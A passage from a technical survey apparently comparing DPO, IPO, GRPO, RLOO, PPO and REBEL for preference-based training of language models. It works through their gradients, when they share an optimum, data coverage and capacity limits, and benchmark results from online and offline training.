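| DPO | Stored pairs with human labels | 42.7 | 53.7 |
| Iterative DPO | Fresh pairs with binary labels | 47.2 | 63.1 |
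| PPO | Fresh responses with rewards | 51.7 | 67.4 |
| REBEL | Fresh pairs with reward differences | 55.1 | 70.2 |

Changing only the loss on fresh pairs, to REBEL's squared loss, raised the score by 7 to 8 points. This gain combines the effects of two changes, because the squared loss drops the sigmoid and uses the size of each reward difference, which a binary label discards. REBEL's policies also ended slightly further from the starting model. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL scored 78.1%, about the same as published figures for PPO (77.6%) and RLOO with four responses (77.9%).

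The choice of loss mattered less when Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one fixed set of pairs, each containing the best and worst of five responses to a prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate was 22.9% for the starting model, 44.9% after DPO and 48.3% after one round of REBEL. On MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, DPO and REBEL scored within 0.5 points of each other.

*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the closed-form policy is the minimum of the squared loss on fresh pairs, and classes IPO (identity preference optimization) as a relaxed version of that loss. IPO needs only to know which response won, because it replaces $\Delta r$ with a fixed margin in the winner's favour. On fresh pairs, its average step is therefore proportional to the exact gradient when the reward is a multiple of the response's win rate against the current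 policy. *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, 2024) presents a method that includes both IPO and the classic policy gradient as special cases.

### DPO as REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1

In Cai's reading of DPO as REINFORCE, the extra weight is the sigmoid, which Cai compares to a soft version of PPO's clipping.

That weight is the important part of the update. Without it, the expected step on fresh pairs would be

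$$\big(2\,\sigma(\Delta r)-1\big)(s_i-s_j).$$

This expression no longer contains the reference policy. It favours the better response however far the policy has moved from the reference, so following it is like training with no KL penalty. The term $-\sigma(\Delta\hat r)$, which comes from the sigmoid, is the only part of DPO's update that pulls the policy back towards the reference.

PPO's clipping and the weight in DPO's gradient both weaken the update once the policy has moved in the favoured direction, but they measure that movement differently. PPO compares a token's probability with its value when the current batch was sampled, so the baseline changes with every batch. DPO compares the policy's probabilities for two whole responses with those of a frozen reference. DPO's expected update is zero when the implicit reward difference between the responses equals the true one, whereas clipping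 has no preferred stopping point. DPO can reach this balance only if the less popular response sometimes wins. If the same response always wins, the weight shrinks but never reaches zero, so DPO keeps increasing the implicit reward difference.

### What "secretly DPO" establishes

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, whose subtitle is *Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, argue that GRPO works because it contrasts good responses with bad ones, rather than because a large group gives an accurate baseline. They call a loss contrastive if its gradient raises the probabilities of positive samples and lowers those of negative ones, with coefficients that depend on the method. For 0/1 rewards, GRPO's update on a group with a share $\hat p$ of correct responses is

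$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average scores of the correct and wrong responses. (This leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length.) DPO's update contains the same kind of difference, so both methods are contrastive.

The definition is too broad to single out DPO. RLOO satisfies it with 0/1 rewards, and so does PPO at $\lambda=1$ whenever its critic predicts values between 0 and 1, because correct responses then get positive advantages and wrong ones negative advantages. The methods differ in what multiplies the difference:

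| Method | Source of the responses | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Current policy | $\frac{G}{G-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p)$ |
| GRPO | Current or recent policy | $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ |
| DPO | Usually a stored dataset | $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_--\hat r_+)$ |

GRPO's multiplier depends on how often the policy succeeds on the prompt, while DPO's depends on how much more the policy already favors the pair's chosen response over the rejected one than the reference does.

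With two responses per prompt, one correct and one wrong, the first two multipliers are both 1/2. Two-response GRPO is then identical to two-response RLOO, consistent with the earlier result that normalization leaves the objective unchanged at $G=2$. It gives an unbiased estimate of the exact policy gradient, so the usual account of GRPO explains this case, although Wu and colleagues present it as infeasible on that account and natural on theirs. Their own calculation is consistent with this, since the advantage it gives a response with reward $r$, averaged over pairs, is the true advantage, $r-p$.

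Their explanation of the variance is also doubtful. They prove that subtracting the score of a wrong response from that of a correct one reduces variance if the two scores are positively correlated, which they expect because both responses answer the same prompt. But for a given prompt the responses are independent samples, so the covariance of their scores is zero and the subtraction adds variance. Only differences between prompts can produce a positive correlation.

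Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) prove in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* that GRPO's and DPO's gradients are positively weighted sums of the same score differences. They infer that DPO keeps GRPO's optimization direction while avoiding repeated sampling from the policy. The theorem is correct, but neither inference follows. Changing the weights can change the direction of the sum even if they all stay positive, as it did for the bold and cautious answers. The differences are also the same only if both methods use the same pairs of responses, so DPO would still need repeated samples from GRPO's current policy.

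Their experiments bear this out. They train a 7-billion-parameter model to use tools over several turns, and for every question they sample four attempts from the current policy and pair the best with the worst. Plain DPO on these pairs did worse than a version of GRPO on all four benchmarks in their ablation:

| Method | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on whole attempts | 61.6 | 61.5 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
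| Flow-GRPO | 69.6 | 77.2 | 33.1 | 40.0 |
| DPO with step-level pairs and reweighting | 81.6 | 81.5 | 41.7 | 50.0 |

The full method beats GRPO, but the improvement comes from comparing individual steps and emphasizing hard pairs, neither of which is part of the claimed equivalence.

### Two responses per prompt or sixteen

The experiments in *It Takes Two* are useful whether or not one accepts its explanation. Wu and colleagues trained three models on about 7,500 mathematics questions, with groups of 2 or 16 responses per question. Every update used 512 responses, which came from 256 questions with groups of 2 and from 32 questions with groups of 16. Training went through the questions ten times, so it used 150,000 responses with groups of 2 and 1.2 million with groups of 16. Groups of 2 also led to an eighth as many updates, so Wu and colleagues compensated by raising the learning rate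 from $10^{-6}$ to $8\times10^{-6}$.

The table gives single-attempt accuracy averaged over five benchmarks, along with training time.

| Model and training questions | Before | $G=2$ | $G=16$ | Hours, $G=2$ | Hours, $G=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
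| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues summarize this as 98.1% of the performance for 21% of the training time. Part of that performance was there before training. Counting only the improvement in the table, groups of 2 still achieved about 94% of what groups of 16 did, with an eighth of the responses.

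We would expect something like this from the theory of group size in the section on RLOO. In the earlier example with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.5, RLOO's gradient for 512 responses has a 17% lower mean squared error with groups of 2 than with groups of 16.

The comparison doesn't isolate group size, because the learning rate and the number of updates changed too. It also lacks a run with groups of 16 that stops after 150,000 responses. If such a run scored nearly as well, the saving would come from stopping early rather than from small groups.

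A small group may contain no correct answer to a hard question. Wu and colleagues address this worry by proving that many groups of 2 are at least as likely to include a correct answer as one large group with the same total number of attempts, provided the policy doesn't get worse. But their experiments don't equalize the attempts. Over ten passes, each question gets 20 attempts with groups of 2 and 160 with groups of 16. If the model solves a question 1% of the time and that rate stays the same, the chance of at least one success is 18% with groups of 2 and 80% with groups of 16. On AIME 2025, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was 9.6 percentage points lower with small groups for the DeepSeek model, but 4.6 points higher for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH.

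### A shared side effect

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one, because its loss depends only on the difference between their log-probabilities. The similarity between DPO's gradient and the policy gradient suggests that GRPO could have the same problem. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for it in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight responses to a question, made one GRPO update and measured how the log-probability of the correct responses changed, resetting the model before each new question. For some questions it barely rose, and for others it fell. These tended to be questions where the wrong responses were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format.

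The algebra explains why. To first order, the average log-probability of the sampled correct responses changes in proportion to

$$\|\bar s_+\|^2-\langle\bar s_+,\bar s_-\rangle.$$

This is negative when the wrong responses' average score points in a similar direction and is longer. Deng and colleagues reduce the penalty on the tokens of wrong responses that contribute most to this effect, which improved accuracy in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Removing the penalty on wrong responses entirely made average performance 1.3% worse than GRPO's.

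The policy's scores average to zero, so over many fresh responses to one prompt, the average score of the wrong ones points in the opposite direction from that of the correct ones. The inner product of these two averages is therefore negative, and a small step along the exact gradient cannot lower the average log-probability of correct responses. When GRPO does lower it, the cause is the particular responses in the group or the form of the step. In DPO, the scores of the stored pairs need not average to zero under the current policy, so training can lower the probability of both responses in a pair on every pass through the data.

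## When DPO reaches the same optimum and when it does not

With unlimited data, DPO's loss has its minimum at the best policy for the KL-penalized objective if three conditions hold: preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model for the reward in question, the policy class contains that best policy, and the pairs cover every response that the reference policy can write. A short proof shows where each condition enters. Let $P$ be the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$. The expected loss on this pair is smallest when

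$$\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big)=P.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, $P=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$, so the implicit reward difference must equal the true reward difference. If the policy class contains $\pi^*$, that policy satisfies this equality for every pair. If the pairs also link all the responses, directly or through other responses, the implicit reward can differ from the true reward only by a constant, and $\pi^*$ is the only policy with that property.

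*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2024) proves a weaker equivalence that doesn't assume preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If some reward function minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, DPO's optimum is the best policy for that reward function. When preferences don't fit the model, DPO and two-stage RLHF therefore fail in the same way, as long as neither the policy nor the reward model is restricted.

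### Preferences that are nearly certain

Suppose the reference pass rate and $\beta$ are both 0.5 in the one-logit example. The penalized objective is highest at $\theta=1/\beta=2$, where the pass rate is $\sigma(2)\approx0.88$. DPO has the same optimum only if the correct response wins 73% of its comparisons with a wrong one, because $\sigma(\beta\theta)=\sigma(1)\approx0.73$. When a verifier labels the pairs, the correct response wins every comparison. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\theta)$, which keeps falling as $\theta$ rises, so DPO pushes the pass rate toward 1 for any $\beta>0$.

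Convergence is slow because the gradient shrinks as the pass rate approaches 1. With small gradient steps, reaching a pass rate of 0.99 takes about four times as long as reaching 0.88, and reaching 0.999 takes about twelve times as long. So how far the policy moves depends largely on when the developer stops training.

Human preferences are rarely this certain, but small datasets can make them look certain. If the better response wins 73% of the time, it wins all of three comparisons with probability 0.39, and a single comparison is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF suffers less from this in practice because developers regularize the reward model. The regularized model underfits the labels and gives finite rewards, whereas fitting them perfectly would require infinite rewards.

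Their remedy is IPO, the squared loss with a fixed margin from the previous section:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The loss increases again once the gap between the log-ratios exceeds $1/(2\beta)$, so the penalty still has an effect when one response is always preferred. The table compares the resulting pass rates in the one-logit example, still with $\beta=0.5$.

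| How often the correct response wins | Penalized objective | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.88 | 0.997 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0.88 | Approaches 1 | 0.73 |

IPO doesn't recover the original optimum in any row, because it maximizes a different reward, the probability of beating a response from the data. This reward can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. When preferences are deterministic, halving IPO's $\beta$ to 0.25 would bring its pass rate to 0.88.

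Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO only on toy problems with three or four responses. When one response won all its comparisons, DPO gave it nearly all the probability at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO kept the policy near the reference when $\beta$ was large.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a policy can have zero IPO loss and still rank a pair wrongly. At $\beta=0.5$ the required gap is 1, so if the reference makes the rejected response more than $e\approx2.7$ times as likely as the preferred one, the rejected response remains more likely. But any KL penalty has this effect. In this example, the original objective also leaves the rejected response more likely if the reference favours it by more than $e^2\approx7.4$ to 1.

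### How the choice of pairs moves the optimum

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the data, as long as every response appears. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He et al., 2026) proves that for any other preferences, the optimum depends on the sampling distribution. More data from the same distribution doesn't remove this dependence.

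Suppose response A beats each of B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry rewards fits these numbers, because under that model a response that usually beats B must beat C more often than B does. At DPO's minimum, each response's predicted average win rate against the sampled responses equals its actual one. The implicit reward therefore ranks responses by their average win rate in the data. If C makes up more than 2/9 of the samples, B ranks above A, because B beats C more often than A does.

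| Share of A, B and C in the samples | DPO's probability of A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 39% | 49% | 13% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 49% | 39% | 13% |

These figures assume $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference. Adding more examples of a weak response reverses the order of the two better ones, although no preference has changed. A reward model fitted to the same pairs would also reverse their order.

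IPO ranks responses by average win rate too. Chen and colleagues prove that, for every fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences under which IPO fails to rank first a response that beats every other response head to head. Sampling good responses more often can restore the right order in such cases. However, if preferences follow a consistent order and are stronger between responses further apart in it, then under some further conditions this sampling also widens the gaps between the responses' probabilities and makes the policy less varied.

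This feedback can build up when each round's policy generates the pairs for the next round. Chen and colleagues studied repeated IPO with each round solved exactly. If each round also uses the current policy as its reference, and the preferences have a strict, strengthening order, the policy eventually always gives the same response. A fixed reference prevents this complete collapse, but the policy can still oscillate. Suppose each of three responses beats the next in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If all samples come from the current policy, the fixed reference is uniform and $\beta=0.1$, the policy keeps oscillating when each win has a probability above about 67%.

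These predictions were checked by iterating the formula on 5,042 preference tables built from human ratings, without training a language model. Only 118 of the tables contained cycles, even though each pair was compared on a randomly chosen quality, which makes cycles more likely. Collapse therefore seems a more common risk than cycling.

### Responses missing from the data

Comparisons between responses reveal only differences in reward. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that the reward becomes unique once we know its value for one reference response. This holds only for responses that a chain of comparisons links to the reference response.

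Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses and a uniform reference, where the data compare only the first two. If those two are preferred equally often, a policy that gives each response a third of the probability has the lowest possible loss, and so does one that gives the first two 1% each and the third 98%. The second policy's divergence from the reference is 0.99, but no term in DPO's loss depends on this divergence. If each response has its own logit, training never changes the third response's logit. In a language model, updates to shared parameters can raise or lower the third response's probability.

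Two-stage RLHF has no comparisons for the missing response either, so its reward model may score that response inaccurately. But once the policy starts to produce it, the sampled KL penalty pulls the policy back. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that Song and colleagues (2024) proved that this is why offline methods such as DPO and IPO need data with broader coverage than online RLHF does. It also reports that adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO doesn't fully close the gap to online methods, so coverage is only part of the explanation.

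Missing responses can also absorb probability when DPO makes the preferred response less likely, the side effect described in the previous section. Suppose the reference gives the preferred and rejected responses 40% each, and all other responses together 20%. These two policies have the same DPO loss:

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 40% | 20% |
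| Preferred response rises | 72.7% | 7.3% | 20% |
| Preferred response falls | 20% | 2% | 78% |

In both trained policies, the preferred response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, and the loss depends only on that ratio. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same observation about IPO.

A fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always a mistake. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, so it lowers the probability of any response whose reward is below $\beta\log Z(x)$. For example, suppose $\beta=1$, the preferred response has reward 1, the rejected one has reward 0, and the reference gives each of them 25%. If all other responses have reward 3, the best policy lowers the preferred response's probability to about 6%. Offline training is dangerous here because the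 probability can move to responses that nobody has graded.

Some developers add a supervised loss that raises the probability of the preferred response. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found no benefit from this when they trained with DPO on regularly refreshed samples of mathematics solutions. The probability of the preferred responses hadn't fallen much even without the added loss. We would expect this on fresh samples, where the scores average to zero.

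### When the policy or the reward model is too limited

No real model can represent every policy or every reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) compares the methods when the policy model cannot represent the optimal policy, the reward model cannot represent the true reward, or both. It assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, unlimited data and exact optimization, and evaluates each policy by the penalized objective with the true reward.

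| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimum | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class does not | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

With the true reward, reinforcement learning finds the best policy in the limited class. DPO finds the policy in that class whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons, which can be a different policy. In the previous section's example, bold answers score either 8 or −1 and average 0.8, but win only 42% of comparisons with cautious answers, which score 0. The policy can control only how often it is bold. For $\beta=1$ and a reference that is bold half the time, the best policy in this class gives bold answers 69% of the time, while DPO's policy gives them 42% of the time, matching their win rate.

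Fresh samples don't help here because that win rate stays the same no matter how often the policy is bold. Shi and colleagues prove that such cases exist in general, even with a sampler designed to bring online DPO close to the true objective.

Suppose instead that the policy can adjust every answer separately, but the reward model must give all bold answers the same score. When fitted to the comparisons, the reward model scores bold answers below cautious ones, so reinforcement learning makes all bold answers less likely. DPO, by contrast, can raise the probability of just the bold answers that score 8.

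Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be a tighter constraint than the reward model in practice. A reward model only has to score finished responses. Even a simple reward can require a complicated policy, because the optimal policy's next-token probabilities depend on how the reference model would continue after each token and how those continuations would score.

They also argue that DPO needs more data. In their two-token example, only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward for the first token. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has a squared error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. For $k=5$ and $d=1{,}000$, these rates differ by a factor of about 29, ignoring constants. However, the estimator that achieves the lower error takes a lot of computation, and the computationally efficient alternative has an error bound of order $\sqrt{k\log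 d/n}$. Their lower bound for DPO requires $n$ to be at least about $d^2$, and for $n$ that large, the efficient estimator's bound is larger than $d/n$. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a practical reward model has an advantage over DPO, although it may have one.

Their experiments used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and safety preferences, with a separate model supplying the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, it beat online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the reward model's last block and output layer, online DPO did better. As the number of comparisons fell from 9,000 to 1,000, ordinary reward models also predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward.

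### Why online training helps when the models are the same size

Swamy and colleagues try to explain why online training outperforms offline training even when the reward model and the policy have the same architecture, starting weights and data. They prove that RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and the policy class contains the optimum. Sampling from the policy can't add information about human preferences either, because the samples are labelled by a reward model trained on the original comparisons.

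The experiments used DPO for both online and offline training, so that the loss stayed the same, and trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and paired the best with the worst. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of preference data changed. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely changed its win rate, which is evidence against the idea that more samples simply make the optimization easier.

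Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can then learn the reward from fewer comparisons than it needs to learn the policy, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. In support, they found that ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than models that had to express the reward as a sum of token log-probabilities, as DPO does. The explanation also predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing:

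| Task | Advantage of online over offline DPO |
|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 10 to 12 points |
| Two-word summaries | About 1 point |
| Summaries graded by word overlap with a hidden human summary | None |

These results fit the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so stored data cover them better. In the word-overlap task, the reward model doesn't receive the human summary as input and may have been too inaccurate to help.

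Another of their experiments suggests that the source of the samples matters too. The stored pairs came from the starting policy, and GPT-4o chose the winners. In this setting, a round of online DPO from the starting policy did about as well as offline DPO. A second round, which started from the offline DPO policy and used new samples from it, still improved the win rate. But GPT-4o also judged the win rate, so offline DPO had the advantage of more accurate labels.

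### Fresh samples or a different loss

Lanchantin and colleagues separate the effect of fresh samples from that of the loss more directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with offline, semi-online and online DPO, and with a version of GRPO that neither divides by response length nor reuses old samples. Offline DPO used responses from the starting model. Semi-online DPO updated the generating model every 5, 10 or 100 steps, and online DPO updated it at every step. A verifier graded answers to mathematics problems, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model graded responses to general requests. The mathematics columns give accuracy in percent, and the last two columns give scores from model judges.

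| Method | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
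| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, samples up to 100 updates old worked as well as fresh ones. On general requests, a delay of 100 updates made training too unstable, but that delay spanned about three passes through the 1,000 training prompts.

Comparing offline with online DPO shows the effect of fresh samples, and comparing online DPO with GRPO shows the effect of the loss. The next table also includes the summarization results from the REBEL paper, where the online methods were iterative DPO and PPO.

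| Test | Gain from fresh samples | Further gain from the policy-gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5.0 | −0.6 |
| NuminaMath | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 29.9 | −7.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 12.2 | 3.9 |
| Summarization, 1.4B | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Summarization, 2.8B | 9.4 | 4.3 |

In mathematics, fresh samples account for essentially all of GRPO's lead over offline DPO. The differences between online DPO and GRPO are within the reported standard errors or close to them, and those errors don't include variation between training runs. On general requests, fresh samples again matter more than the choice of loss, and each loss does better on one of the two benchmarks. In summarization, the change from iterative DPO to PPO accounts for about half of PPO's lead over offline DPO in the smaller model and a third in the larger one. Neither step in that comparison changes only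 one thing, because iterative DPO also replaces human labels with a reward model's, and PPO also uses the size of each reward.

Two further tests by Lanchantin and colleagues support the view that the choice of loss matters little on math tasks. Averaging the DPO loss over every pair of one correct and one wrong response gave about the same results as using one random pair. Adding GRPO's loss to the DPO loss also made little difference. Both results fit the algebra in the previous section, where GRPO and DPO differ mainly in how they weight such pairs.

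However, their online DPO results don't show that the original objective and DPO share an optimum, because in some runs they replaced the reference with the current policy whenever they updated the generating model. In mathematics, keeping the reference fixed made responses more likely to suddenly become very short and lose accuracy. The variety of next-token choices also dropped sharply during mathematics training with both online DPO and GRPO. Offline DPO showed no such drop, but the measurement used responses from the starting model and could have missed one.
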